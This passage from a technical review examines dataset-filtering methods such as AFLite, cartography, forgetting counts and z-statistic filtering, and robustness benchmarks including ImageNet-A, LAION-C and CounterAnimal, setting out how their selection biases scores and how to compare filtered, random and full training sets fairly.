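| ResNet-18 | 69.5 | 27.6 | 32.1 | 19.4 | 1.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 75.8 | 36.2 | 35.4 | 22.9 | 0.2 |
| ViT-B/32 | 75.8 | 30.9 | 41.3 | 26.8 | 9.6 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 75.0 | 66.3 | 87.7 | 58.2 | 71.3 |

ResNet-50 and ViT-B/32 have the same accuracy on ImageNet, but ViT-B/32 leads by six points on ImageNet-R and trails by five on ObjectNet. As with the NLI sets, a study that reports only one of these may give the wrong impression.

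Filtering could also raise scores on the two drawing sets by increasing the share of drawings in the training data, even if the model still depends just as much on artifacts in photographs. ImageNet consists mainly of photographs, so any drawings among its training images are unusual for their class, and a filter that removes predictable images may keep most of them. A researcher can check for this by counting the drawings in the training set before and after filtering.

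ImageNet-C is less useful for detecting reliance on backgrounds because its corruptions, like tiny adversarial perturbations, leave the background in place. Taesiri and colleagues also point out that its makers cropped each image to the centre before corrupting it, which in some cases removed the main object. Scores on ImageNet-C depend heavily on data augmentation, which alters training images at random. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, cite a finding by Mintun and colleagues that augmentations proposed for robustness worked well only because they resembled ImageNet-C's corruptions. A comparison of training subsets therefore has to use the same augmentation throughout.

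### How ImageNet-A was selected

In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues first chose 200 ImageNet classes for which a mistake would be serious. They left out fine distinctions, such as Norwich terrier versus Norfolk terrier, because confusing those is a less serious error than confusing a Persian cat with a candle. They also left out rare classes, classes that tend to overlap (such as "bee" and "honeycomb"), and classes that often appear as backgrounds (such as "valley").

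They then downloaded many candidate images for each class, using labels and tags supplied by the public. The images came from the photo site Flickr, the search engine DuckDuckGo, and iNaturalist, a site where people share observations of wildlife.

To remove easy candidates, the researchers used two ResNet-50 classifiers trained on ImageNet. They trained one further on just the 200 classes and ignored the other's outputs for the remaining 800. They ran both classifiers on ten crops of each image and deleted the image if either one classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a probability above 15%. Some mistakes, such as confusing Persian cats with lynxes, were very common among the remaining images, so they kept at most 15 images for each confusion.

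Finally, graduate students who had memorised the classes searched this shortlist by hand for clear, correctly labelled images that showed only one of the classes. Of 81,413 dragonfly photographs, 8,925 remained after filtering with the classifiers, 1,452 made the shortlist and the students chose 80, though hundreds more would have qualified. The students' accuracy on the final set was about 90%, roughly what an ordinary classifier scores on normal ImageNet images of the same classes.

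Only 11% of the dragonfly photographs remained after filtering with the two classifiers, so a model that fails on nearly all of ImageNet-A may still recognise most dragonflies that people photograph.

ImageNet-A's images are hard to classify for many reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues looked at tens of thousands of candidate images and noticed that classifiers associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds and snow with shovels. Filtering is meant to address background artifacts of this kind. But the classifiers also mistook digital clocks for keyboards, and labelled a swimming alligator as a cliff, a lynx or a fox squirrel in different pictures. We therefore can't tell from a gain on ImageNet-A which of these problems has become less common.

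### The selecting model and its relatives

The two classifiers used to select ImageNet-A score zero on it by construction. Similar models do little better, and accuracy rises as the architecture becomes less similar. A new ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch scored 2.17%, and the larger ResNet-152 scored 6.1%. Replacing the internal blocks of ResNet-50 with a newer design raised its score to 14.6%. DeiT-base, a vision transformer trained only on ImageNet, reached 28.2%. As with the NLI sets, these scores depend on both a model's quality and how much it differs from the models used for selection.

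AlexNet's scores show the effect of selection. In the table from Taesiri and colleagues, it scores about 20 points below ResNet-50 on ImageNet and also scores lower on ObjectNet, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, yet it scores 1.8% on ImageNet-A while ResNet-50 scores 0.2%. AlexNet does better there because its mistakes differ from those used to select the images, surely not because it is more robust.

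The same thing happened when CLIP selected the images. To build their own benchmark, ImageNet-Hard, Taesiri and colleagues searched ImageNet and several of its variants for images that CLIP ViT-L/14 misclassified however they cropped them. After they removed doubtful labels, 10,980 images remained. CLIP ViT-L/14, the best of the six models on all four of the other sets in the table, scores 1.9% on ImageNet-Hard, and a version that takes larger images scores 2.0%. AlexNet scores 7.3% and ResNet-50 scores 14.7%.

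ImageNet-A can mislead a study of filtering that uses ResNet-50, because the model trained on all of ImageNet is nearly a copy of the two models used to select the test images and will share most of their mistakes. A model trained on any subset, even a random one, will make somewhat different mistakes and could score a point or two higher for that reason alone. Using an architecture less similar to ResNet-50 avoids most of this problem. Le Bras and colleagues used EfficientNet, which is still a convolutional network but starts from a much higher score.

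The amount of training data also strongly affects accuracy. EfficientNet-B7 was less accurate when trained on a random 40% of ImageNet than on the full dataset. When Hendrycks and colleagues pretrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet about ten times as large, its accuracy rose from 2.17% to 11.41%.

### The ImageNet validation set after AFLite

Le Bras and colleagues also used AFLite, with features from EfficientNet-B7, to make a harder version of the ImageNet validation set. The images that AFLite kept are more varied than the ones it removed. For instance, it kept a picture of a cocoon in the monarch butterfly class and pictures of chickadees in unusual poses.

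EfficientNet-B7's score fell from 84.4% to 63.5% when, as with SNLI, the model was both trained and tested on filtered data. A model trained on a random 40% of ImageNet scored 78.8% on the ordinary validation set, so less data explains 5.6 points of the drop, and filtering both the training and test images explains the other 15.3.

Other EfficientNets don't seem to have a larger drop than ResNets, even though EfficientNet-B7 supplied the features. The table compares two pairs of models, and its last column gives the drop that remains after accounting for the smaller training set.

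| Model | Full data, ordinary test | Random 40%, ordinary test | Filtered 40%, filtered test | Drop from random 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.3 | 69.6 | 50.2 | 19.4 |
| ResNet-50 | 79.2 | 68.9 | 50.1 | 18.8 |
| EfficientNet-B7 | 84.4 | 78.8 | 63.5 | 15.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 80.6 | 71.0 | 53.3 | 17.7 |

EfficientNet-B7, the model used to build the filter, has the smallest drop of the eight models that Le Bras and colleagues tested. It is also the strongest of them, which may hide some penalty for having been used in the filtering. Comparing filters built with different models revealed such a penalty on SNLI, but ImageNet has only one filter, so the same comparison is not possible.

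Like AFLite-filtered SNLI, this set isn't a fair test of a model trained on AFLite's selection against one trained on all the data, and it may contain many questionable labels. Some of these may be on images that show several objects but are labelled with only one. Taesiri and colleagues found such images among the 0.39% of ImageNet validation images that no ImageNet-trained model in their study could classify correctly under any crop.

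### Object size and position

ObjectNet and ImageNet-A are meant to test recognition of objects in unusual poses, forms and settings. Taesiri and colleagues found that a good part of the difficulty comes from how the picture is framed. They resized each image to 36 scales and cropped it at nine positions per scale, making 324 crops in all. They counted the images for which at least one crop led a model to the right answer.

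That count is inflated, because 324 guesses are enough to cover all 200 classes in ImageNet-A. Comparing the nine crop positions is more informative because each had about the same number of attempts. Centre crops scored up to 25 points higher than crops from the worst position in ImageNet-A, and up to 23 points higher in ObjectNet. In the other datasets the difference was only one to five points. Taesiri and colleagues attribute ObjectNet's centre bias to the long, narrow shape of phone photographs.

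Enlarging each ImageNet-A image and keeping only the middle raised ResNet-50's accuracy from below 1% to 14.6%, with no change to the model. The same step raised ViT-B/32's accuracy from 9.6% to 24.7%, about the same as the 24.1% achieved by a published method for making vision transformers more robust. So the models can recognise the object in many of these images once it fills the frame.

The selection procedure may have favoured images with small objects in the middle. Hendrycks and colleagues deleted images that ResNet-50 recognised in any of ten crops, but each crop still covered most of the picture. A small central object would stay small in all ten, so ResNet-50 could fail to recognise it in any of them, and the image would stay in the set.

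A filter might keep more training images with small objects, since their labels are probably harder to predict. The resulting model could then score higher on ImageNet-A or ObjectNet because it recognises small objects better, while still depending on backgrounds as much as before. Testing every model on both the standard crop and an enlarged centre would help to detect this. If the gain over a model trained on a random subset with the same number of images disappears on the enlarged images, object size is the likely explanation. The check suits ImageNet-trained models better than CLIP, which did not benefit from zooming to the centre.

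### Whether these sets are OOD for models trained on web images

CLIP ViT-L/14 is no better than ResNet-50 on ImageNet, but it leads by 30 points on ObjectNet, 35 on ImageNet-Sketch and 52 on ImageNet-R. It may have learned features that transfer better. Its training data may also have included many sketches, paintings and oddly posed objects, in which case these test sets do not differ much from what it was trained on.

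Whether a test set is OOD depends on the training set. Heavy blur is new to a model trained only on ImageNet's mostly clean photographs, but blurred pictures are common on the web. Li and colleagues searched LAION-400M, a public collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related words. They easily found images with similar noise, blur, weather effects and digital damage. For changes of style, they cite work by Mayilvahanan and colleagues showing that the usual test sets overlap with LAION-400M. So models trained on LAION have already seen images like those in the test sets, even if none of the test images were taken from LAION.

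Li and colleagues also measured the distance between datasets with the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the average and spread of a network's features for two collections of images. LAION was about 40 from ImageNet-C and about 70 from a new set they built to be less familiar. FID compares whole collections, so a large distance doesn't rule out that LAION contains some similar images. Given LAION's size, even a small fraction could be many thousands.

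Exposure may explain CLIP's high scores, though this evidence does not prove it, so the scores cannot settle the question. Filtering web data makes the question harder to settle, because a filter that removes or keeps sketches changes how different ImageNet-Sketch is from the training set.

### LAION-C

The new set that Li and colleagues built is LAION-C, which uses distortions so artificial that they should be rare even on the web. There are six of them:

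- Mosaic replaces each tile of the image with a small picture of a similar average colour.
- Glitched shifts parts of the image sideways and separates its colour channels.
- Vertical Lines redraws the image as short, bent line segments.
- Geometric Shapes covers it with squares, circles and stars.
- Stickers covers it with patches of other photographs.
- Luminance Checkerboard brightens and darkens alternate squares.

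The images come from the ImageNet validation set. To make the test practical for people, Li and colleagues merged 285 ImageNet classes into 16 broad ones, such as dog, boat and chair, and chose 273 images for each. Applying six distortions at five levels of intensity gives about 131,000 test images. They set the highest level so that either people or a standard vision transformer would do no better than guessing, which is right about 6% of the time.

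Nineteen students also took the test in a laboratory. They looked at each image for 2.5 seconds, then had two seconds to click one of 16 icons. The table gives accuracy in per cent for some of the models and for people, over all six distortions and for four of them.

| | All six | Mosaic | Glitched | Luminance | Stickers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EVA-G (large vision transformer) | 67.5 | 48.8 | 70.8 | 97.2 | 53.4 |
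| CLIP ViT-H, trained on LAION, then ImageNet | 57.3 | 45.2 | 69.8 | 88.2 | 24.6 |
| GPT-4o | 54.1 | 42.8 | 65.1 | 80.1 | 36.5 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 50.2 | 34.9 | 46.2 | 84.4 | 38.1 |
| ResNet-50 | 19.9 | 28.0 | 20.8 | 23.4 | 7.0 |
| Best person | 55.2 | 58.0 | 78.7 | 63.4 | 35.7 |
| Average person | 47.0 | 50.8 | 71.0 | 53.1 | 29.1 |

Li and colleagues tested whether models score low on LAION-C because its distortions destroy the image. They fine-tuned the CLIP ViT-H model on training images with the same distortions. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on Mosaic and from 51.2% to 93.6% on Vertical Lines, so most of the information was still in the images. LAION-C also leaves more room for improvement than ImageNet-C, on which the models in the study averaged around 60% or more.

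LAION-C has a serious weakness as a test for artifacts. Its Stickers images hide between 66% and 92% of the object, depending on the level, yet the best models did much better on them than the best person. Li and colleagues suspect that the models used the background visible between the stickers. If so, a model that had learned to ignore backgrounds would score lower on Stickers, and a study of filtering would wrongly conclude that filtering had failed. LAION-C measures whether a model copes with strange images, not whether it has stopped using artifacts in normal ones.

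### CounterAnimal

CounterAnimal uses unaltered photographs to test directly how much a model relies on backgrounds. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) argue that older test sets target artifacts in ImageNet and so may miss those CLIP learns from web data.

"A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features" collected the latest 300 to 800 iNaturalist photographs for each of a number of ImageNet's animal classes. It removed unclear or mislabelled pictures by hand and labelled the background of each remaining one as snow, grass, water, sky and so on. It then measured the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on LAION-400M, on each combination of animal and background, and kept the animals for which accuracy varied by more than five points between backgrounds. For each animal, photographs with the background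 on which CLIP did best went into an "easy" group, and those with the background on which it did worst went into a "hard" group. The model scored 97.6% on polar bears on snow and 70.9% on polar bears on grass. For vultures, it scored 87.8% against the sky and 41.8% in trees.

The finished set has 45 classes, with 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs. The most useful result is the drop in accuracy from the easy photographs to the hard ones, in percentage points.

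| Model | Training data | Easy | Hard | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32 (selected the images) | LAION-400M | 67.1 | 37.0 | 30.2 |
| CLIP ViT-B/32 | OpenAI's web data | 69.1 | 45.6 | 23.5 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | OpenAI's web data | 73.1 | 56.6 | 16.5 |
| CLIP ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 87.6 | 77.0 | 10.6 |
| ViT-B/32 | ImageNet | 79.8 | 64.4 | 15.5 |
| ViT-B/16 | ImageNet | 85.0 | 75.0 | 10.0 |
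| ResNet-50 | ImageNet | 81.4 | 66.1 | 15.4 |
| ConvNeXt-L | ImageNet | 89.1 | 81.5 | 7.7 |

Every CLIP model that Wang and colleagues tested did worse on the hard group, so the split captures more than the quirks of the model used to select it. Wang and colleagues also conclude that ImageNet models are more robust than CLIP to these backgrounds. That is true of this set, but it is weak evidence about which kind of model is more robust in general, because the split was selected using a CLIP model. The images in ImageNet-A were selected using ResNet-50, and CLIP is far ahead there. On both sets, the kind of model not used for selection does better. *From What to How* (2025) gives some evidence in CLIP's favour. It reports that CLIP is less affected by misleading visual cues than linear classifiers are, on a collection that includes 50 artifacts known from earlier work.

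The background may not explain the whole drop. Animals in different places are also photographed from different distances and angles, and a vulture in a tree doesn't look much like a vulture in flight. *Concept Regions Matter* (2025) traces many of CLIP's errors on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, scale and confusion between similar species. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) tested CLIP models with a method that separates the object from its background. For two of the models, this hardly changed the drops of about 10 and 6 points, so something other than the background must cause much of them.

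CounterAnimal is still in use, but the names for its two groups vary. The project page, *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?*, calls the hard group "counter", while *SwordBench* (2026) calls the groups "common" and "uncommon". *SwordBench* also uses the groups differently, taking its training images from the common group and testing on the uncommon group.

CounterAnimal has an advantage over ImageNet-A for a study that filters ImageNet. Its images were selected without using any ImageNet-trained model, so the selection puts neither the full-data model nor the filtered one at a disadvantage. But weaker models tend to have larger drops in accuracy: AlexNet loses 20.3 points and ConvNeXt-L loses 7.7. A filtered model may therefore show a larger drop just because it has less training data. Comparing it with a model trained on a random subset of the same size would show whether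 this is the case.

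## Filtering the training set

AFLite, dataset cartography, forgetting counts and z-filtering all score the training examples and keep a subset, but they score them differently. AFLite tests whether simple classifiers can predict an example's label without having trained on that example. Cartography and forgetting counts track a model's predictions for an example while the model trains on it. Z-filtering identifies words and other features that occur too often with one label. These methods can therefore select quite different subsets of the same dataset, and a researcher can find problems with some of these subsets before testing generalisation.

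### How AFLite works

Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced AFLite to build WinoGrande, a set of sentences with a blank that a model fills by choosing between two options. Earlier adversarial filtering methods retrained a large model in every round. AFLite trains one large model at the start and after that only linear classifiers, which cost little. As Le Bras and colleagues describe it, the procedure has six steps:

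1. Train a model on a small random sample of the data, then discard that sample.
2. Run every remaining example x through the model and save the output of its last hidden layer. This list of numbers, Φ(x), represents the example in all later steps.
3. Split the remaining examples at random into a training part of t examples and a held-out part. Train a linear classifier on the training part and use it to predict the labels of the held-out part. Do this m times, with a new split each time.
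4. Give each example a predictability score, the share of its held-out predictions that were correct.
5. Remove the k examples with the highest scores, but none that scores below a threshold τ.
6. Repeat from step 3, and stop when fewer than k examples reach τ or when only n examples are left.

The large model was RoBERTa-large for SNLI, trained on 10% of the data, and EfficientNet-B7 for ImageNet, trained on 20%. These samples must be discarded because a model can memorise the examples it trains on. The features of those examples might then reveal their labels, which would make all of them look predictable.

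To make the harder SNLI benchmark of 92,000 pairs, Le Bras and colleagues set m = 64, t = 50,000, k = 10,000 and τ = 0.75. Removing the 10% sample leaves about 495,000 pairs. Each split holds out about 445,000 of them (90%), so a typical pair is held out in 58 of the 64 splits. If the classifiers predict its label correctly in 52 of those, its score is 52/58 = 0.90. This is above 0.75, so AFLite removes the pair if its score is among the 10,000 highest. Otherwise the pair stays for the next round and gets a new score from new classifiers. Going from 495,000 pairs to 92,000 takes about 40 rounds and roughly 2,600 linear classifiers.

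The scores get less precise as the set shrinks. Because t stays at 50,000, each pair is held out only about 29 times once 92,000 pairs are left. For a pair that is classified correctly 75% of the time, the standard error of the score rises from about 0.06 to about 0.08 (treating the splits as independent), so chance has more influence on which pairs cross the threshold.

For their out-of-distribution tests, Le Bras and colleagues fixed n at 182,000 SNLI pairs instead of relying on τ, because somewhat more training data helps on such tests. The paper gives inconsistent sizes for the filtered ImageNet subset, which is 40% of the dataset in the main text but 640,000 images, or half, in the appendix. If the appendix is right, the filtered subset was a quarter larger than the random 40% used for comparison.

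### Why AFLite only approximates its goal

AFLite's goal is a subset whose labels are as hard as possible to predict from Φ. Le Bras and colleagues define the representation bias of a subset S as the accuracy that classifiers from some family M (here, linear ones) achieve on average on held-out parts of S:

R(Φ, S, M) = E_T [ accuracy on T of a classifier trained on the rest of S ],

where T is a randomly chosen held-out part. The ideal filter would pick, from all subsets with at least n examples, the one with the lowest R.

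Even for a single subset, computing R exactly would mean training a classifier for every possible split. Le Bras and colleagues get round this by rewriting R as an average over examples. If all held-out parts have the same size, then

R(Φ, S, M) = (1/|S|) Σ p(i),

where p(i) is the probability that a classifier trained without example i predicts its label correctly. The m random splits give an estimate of p(i) for every example at once.

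Finding the best subset is still intractable, since the number of ways to choose 92,000 pairs from 495,000 has about 100,000 digits. Keeping only the examples with the lowest scores isn't enough either, because each score depends on the other examples in the set. A contradiction containing "nobody" may be predictable only because many other contradictions contain "nobody". If most of those are removed, the last few may become hard to predict and could stay. AFLite removes the most predictable examples, rescores the rest, and repeats, without looking ahead to how each removal will change the remaining scores.

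Rescoring also helps with the reversed artifact that Gururangan and colleagues warned about. If AFLite's removals left "no" associated with the other two labels, the next round's classifiers could learn that association, and AFLite would start removing the examples that fit it. This may partly explain why filtering SNLI in a single pass left an easier set than the full algorithm did.

Le Bras and colleagues also tested AFLite on artificial data with a planted artifact. The points of two classes form concentric circles, which no straight line can separate, and three quarters of the points have extra features that reveal the class. When the circles were far apart, filtering cut a linear classifier's accuracy from 83.5% to 50.7%, about what guessing would give. The accuracy of a support vector machine that can draw curved boundaries fell only from 97.0% to 90.7%. When the circles were closest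 together, the support vector machine's accuracy fell further, from 83.8% to 70.7%.

This test is easier for AFLite than real data would be. A linear classifier can't separate the circles, so any example it predicts reliably must contain the artifact. But RoBERTa's features come from a model that has already learned something about inference, so a linear classifier can get many SNLI pairs right without relying on artifacts, and AFLite removes those pairs too.

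### Dataset cartography

Cartography uses the model's own training run. A researcher trains the model on the full dataset for E epochs (passes through the data). After each epoch e, the researcher records p_e, the probability that the model gives to the example's true label, meaning the label in the dataset, even if that label is wrong. Swayamdipta and colleagues compute two numbers from these probabilities, their mean, called confidence, and their standard deviation, called variability:

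confidence: μ = (1/E) Σ p_e

variability: σ = √[ (1/E) Σ (p_e − μ)² ]

Suppose a model trains for five epochs and gives one example's true label the probabilities 0.2, 0.8, 0.3, 0.9 and 0.4. The confidence is the mean, 2.6/5 = 0.52. The squared distances from the mean add up to 0.388, so the variability is √(0.388/5) = 0.28, and the example is ambiguous. Another example, with probabilities 0.90, 0.95, 0.97, 0.98 and 0.99, has a confidence of 0.96 and a variability of 0.03, so it is easy to learn. If the probability stays near 0.05, confidence and variability are both low and the example is hard to learn.

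No fixed values separate these regions. To build a training subset, Swayamdipta and colleagues rank the examples and keep a chosen share, such as the third with the highest variability. An example can't combine very high variability with very high or very low confidence, because probabilities lie between 0 and 1, so the variability σ is at most √(μ(1 − μ)), where μ is the confidence. That limit is 0.5 at a confidence of 0.5, but only about 0.2 at a confidence of 0.96. Choosing the most variable examples therefore tends to exclude examples the model always gets right, which are the majority in SNLI, and examples it always gets wrong.

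The measures are fairly stable across random seeds, with an average correlation of at least 0.75 between runs on WinoGrande. But an example that is ambiguous for one model may be easy for another, so a subset chosen with RoBERTa may not suit a different architecture.

Neither measure depends on the order of the probabilities. If the ambiguous example's probabilities had been 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, its confidence and variability would be the same, although the model would have learned it steadily instead of fluctuating. High variability can therefore mean that the model's predictions kept fluctuating, or that the model took a few epochs to learn or memorise the example.

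### Forgetting counts

Forgetting counts do depend on order. *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning* (Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues, 2018) counts a forgetting event whenever a model misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the last time the example came up in training. If the model was right about the ambiguous example only at 0.8 and 0.9, it forgot the example twice in the original order and never in the sorted one. Toneva and colleagues call an example unforgettable if the model learns it and never gets it wrong again, and they rank examples the model never learns as the most forgotten.

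CIFAR-10 has 50,000 small training images in ten classes, and 31.3% of them were unforgettable in all five training runs. These tend to be obvious cases, such as a plane in a clear sky. When Toneva and colleagues removed the least-forgotten 30% of the images and retrained the model, test accuracy stayed about the same, whereas removing images at random quickly lowered it. Because the test images came from the same distribution as the training images, these results show that many training images are redundant, but not whether removing them makes a model rely less on cues such as a clear sky.

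The ranking takes fairly little compute. It was stable after 75 of the 200 epochs, and a ranking from ResNet18 also worked for a WideResNet that took four times as long to train. Forgetting counts are less suited to fine-tuning a language model, which takes only a few epochs. Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI for six epochs, in which a model can forget an example at most three times. Many examples would therefore have the same count, and the choice between them would be random.

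The 2024 survey *Memorization in deep learning* describes a later variant called second-split forgetting time. This method fine-tunes the trained network on a held-out part of the data and records the epoch after which the network gets an original training example wrong.

### The z-statistic filter

The z-statistic filter targets artifacts that people have already identified. Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, list features that in their view should not predict the label. The list includes words and word pairs, the length of the hypothesis, its overlap with the premise, and the prediction of a BERT model that sees only the hypothesis. For a feature x that occurs in n examples, of which a share p̂ have the label l, they calculate

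z(x, l) = (p̂ − 1/3) / √[ (1/3)(2/3)/n ].

The statistic z is the distance between p̂, the share of hypotheses containing a word that have a given label, and one third, measured in units of the variation expected from chance. If 400 of the 900 hypotheses that contain a word are contradictions, z is 7.1. If 4 of 9 are, the share is the same but z is only 0.7, which could easily arise by chance. In SNLI, "outside" has a z of 102 for entailment and "sleeping" has a z of 93 for contradiction.

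The filter builds a new dataset batch by batch. Before each batch, it finds the features with the highest z for each label among the examples kept so far (Wu and colleagues use 20). It then rejects any new example that has a feature listed for its own label. If "nobody" is listed for contradiction, the filter rejects contradictions containing "nobody" but can still accept neutral pairs containing it, which weakens the association between the word and the contradiction label. The filter kept 127,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training pairs.

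Wu and colleagues mostly used the filter to select pairs written by the language model GPT-2. Their main datasets add hundreds of thousands of these pairs, so good results with those datasets are not evidence that filtering alone improves generalisation.

The formula assumes that each feature should occur equally often with all three labels, which is too strict for some features. Even in a dataset without artifacts, a hypothesis made entirely of words from the premise is more likely to be entailed than one full of new words. A filter that evens out word overlap across the labels removes some of the shortcut that HANS measures, but also some real information about the task.

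### What each method needs, keeps and costs

| Method | What it needs | What it keeps | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AFLite | Features from a model trained on a discarded sample | Examples that linear classifiers often get wrong | One model trained on a small sample, then thousands of linear classifiers |
| Cartography | The probability of each true label after every epoch | Usually the examples with the highest variability | One training run on the full dataset |
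| Forgetting counts | A record of right and wrong predictions during training | The most-forgotten examples | One training run, possibly shortened or with a smaller network |
| Z-statistic filter | A list of suspect features | Examples without the strongest cues for their own label | One hypothesis-only model, then counting |

The z-statistic filter is the only one of the four that identifies the cue behind each rejection, so a researcher can check whether the cue is an artifact. It can't find cues missing from its list, although its hypothesis-only model covers many cues within one sentence. It would also be hard to use on ImageNet, because images have no ready-made features like words to count. The other methods work on any classification dataset and need no list, but they don't show why an example was easy.

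None of the methods determines how much data to keep. Even AFLite requires someone to choose a threshold, and cartography and forgetting counts only rank the examples.

Swayamdipta and colleagues compared three of the methods on WinoGrande by training RoBERTa-large on a third of the data selected by each. In-distribution accuracy was 78.7% with the most ambiguous examples, 76.8% with AFLite's selection, 75.5% with the most-forgotten examples and 73.3% with a random third, compared with 79.7% for the full dataset. However, the official in-distribution evaluation data had already been filtered with AFLite, so the comparison may favour any subset of harder examples.

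### Wrong labels among the hard examples

A wrong label is hard to predict, so a filter that keeps hard examples will usually keep wrong labels too. Toneva and colleagues changed the labels of 20% of CIFAR-10 at random. The relabelled images became the most forgotten in the dataset, and none was unforgettable. Removing the most-forgotten images from the original CIFAR-10 also did less harm than removing images forgotten somewhat less often, so some of the most-forgotten images may have been lowering the model's accuracy.

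Swayamdipta and colleagues found many wrong labels already in the data. They flipped 1% of WinoGrande's labels, retrained the model, and taught a simple classifier to recognise the flipped examples by the model's low confidence in their labels. In a similar experiment on SNLI, a classifier flagged about 15,000 training pairs. Two of the researchers relabelled 50 flagged pairs and 50 others without seeing the original labels. They judged 76% of the flagged pairs to be mislabelled or too ambiguous to label, against 4% of the others. One hard-to-learn pair is labelled as a contradiction, though its premise is "Pedestrians walking down the street passing The Temple Bar" and its hypothesis is "The pedestrians are outside".

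The flagged pairs make up under 3% of SNLI, but they have the lowest confidence, so they would all end up in a subset made of the hardest third and make up about 8% of it. Selecting by variability avoids many of them, because a wrong label has low variability when the model gives it a low probability in every epoch. It doesn't avoid all of them. Some of the flipped WinoGrande examples became more variable, perhaps because the model began to memorise the wrong label.

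AFLite can remove wrong labels when an artifact predicts them. In one of the artificial datasets, Le Bras and colleagues flipped the labels of some points that had the planted artifact, and AFLite removed most of those points. AFLite removes only examples whose given label is predictable, so the artifact must have matched the flipped labels. An annotator's random mistake has no such cue and will probably stay in the filtered set.

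If hard examples are harmful because their labels are wrong, they should be more useful in data without annotation errors. In *Harnessing Dataset Cartography for Improved Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, İnce, Zeraati and colleagues (2023) used two such datasets, both generated by programs. In COGS, a model translates sentences such as "A frog hopped" into logical formulas, and the test sentences combine familiar words in new ways. Training on the hardest third gave 53.5% accuracy, compared with 18.7% for a random third and 42.5% for the full dataset. The hardest third helped less on the other dataset, CFQ, where it gave 36.6%, compared with 34.0% for a random third and 38.7% for the full dataset.

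These results fit the explanation but don't prove it. İnce and colleagues also trained their models from scratch, on a task that requires writing out a whole formula. Either difference from the SNLI experiments could affect which examples are useful.

İnce and colleagues also had to repair their subsets, because the selection could drop every example containing a particular word. They added examples with the missing words and removed others to keep each subset the same size. An ImageNet filter could leave a class with very few images, so it is worth counting the images in each class after filtering.

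### Changed label proportions

AFLite treats every label alike, but some labels are easier to predict than others. One possible reason for the surplus of neutral pairs in filtered SNLI is that single words predict neutral less strongly. In Wu and colleagues' figures, the strongest word cues for entailment and contradiction have z values of about 100 and 90, while the strongest for neutral is about 64. This can't be the whole explanation, because the hypothesis-only model's prediction is about as strongly associated with neutral as with the other two labels.

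The surplus can distort test results as well as training, because a model that has learned to answer "neutral" more often can score higher on the non-entailment half of HANS for that reason alone.

Wu and colleagues guard against skewed labels by giving every example the same dummy feature. If too many of the kept examples are neutral, this feature gets a high z-statistic for neutral, and the filter can start rejecting neutral pairs. With AFLite or cartography, a researcher could guard against the same skew by ranking examples within each label and keeping an equal number from each.

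### Training collapse

A subset can also be so difficult that the model learns nothing from it. When Swayamdipta and colleagues trained RoBERTa-large on the most ambiguous 50%, 33% or 25% of WinoGrande, it learned the task well. With the most ambiguous 17%, it did no better than guessing between the two options, even after several restarts with new random seeds. Too little data can't be the cause, because the 17% subset has nearly 7,000 examples and the model learned from random subsets of that size and smaller, failing only with a random 1% of the data.

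Replacing a tenth of the 17% subset with about 700 easy examples was enough to make training work. The model then had higher accuracy than one trained on a random subset of the same size on the in-distribution test, but not on the OOD test. Replacing too many of the ambiguous examples lowered accuracy again. The easy examples may contain artifacts, but they seem to give the model a clear signal to start learning from.

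Whether training on a subset fails can also depend on how the researcher measures the model's confidence. İnce and colleagues tried three ways of scoring confidence over a whole output sequence. Training on the most ambiguous third of COGS gave 3.3% accuracy with one measure, and 20.3% and 26.7% with the other two. Training on the easiest third gave almost zero accuracy with all three.

Le Bras and colleagues describe a variant of AFLite that might lower the risk of collapse, but they did not test it. The variant chooses which examples to remove at random, with probability proportional to their scores, instead of always removing those with the highest scores. Some easy examples would then remain in the filtered set by chance.

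## Setting up a fair comparison

An experiment to show whether filtering helps needs at least three models with the same architecture, one trained on the full dataset D, one on the filtered subset F, and one on a random subset R the same size as F. The researcher scores each model on the same unfiltered in-distribution test set and on several out-of-distribution sets.

### What each arm contributes

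The comparison needs R because training on fewer examples can itself improve generalisation, and without R that gain would be credited to the choice of examples. In an experiment by Le Bras and colleagues, RoBERTa was tested on the part of NLI Diagnostics that requires knowledge of the world. It scored 51.8% after training on all of SNLI and 53.9% after training on the 182,000 SNLI pairs chosen by AFLite, so filtering appeared to add 2.1 points. But it scored 56.4% after training on a random 182,000 pairs. Reducing the number of pairs had therefore raised the score by 4.6 points, and choosing them with AFLite instead of at random had lowered it by 2.5.

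Without D, nobody can tell whether filtering was worth doing. On ImageNet-A, AFLite's selection beat a random one but not the full dataset.

The ID test set shows how much ID performance the model loses when it improves on other test sets, and whether it has become better or worse at everything. It has to be unfiltered, because a filtered test set resembles F more than it resembles D.

One OOD test set cannot substitute for the others. *The Curse of Performance Instability in Analysis Datasets* (Zhou, Nie and colleagues, 2020) tracked accuracy on 15 NLI test sets during training. Scores on SNLI and the two halves of MultiNLI rose and fell together, with rank correlations above 0.95, but the correlations between other pairs of sets were low.

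Two refinements to R take little extra effort. A single random subset may be unusually good by chance, so it is better to draw a new one for every training run. If the filter has changed the balance of labels, as AFLite does on SNLI, a second random subset with F's label proportions separates the effect of that balance from the effect of which examples the filter keeps within each label.

### Training time and tuning

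F is smaller than D, so the two models cannot train for the same number of both epochs and optimisation steps. With 32 pairs per step, three epochs take about 51,600 steps on SNLI's 550,000 pairs, but only about 17,100 on 182,000 pairs. Matching the number of steps would take about nine epochs on the smaller set.

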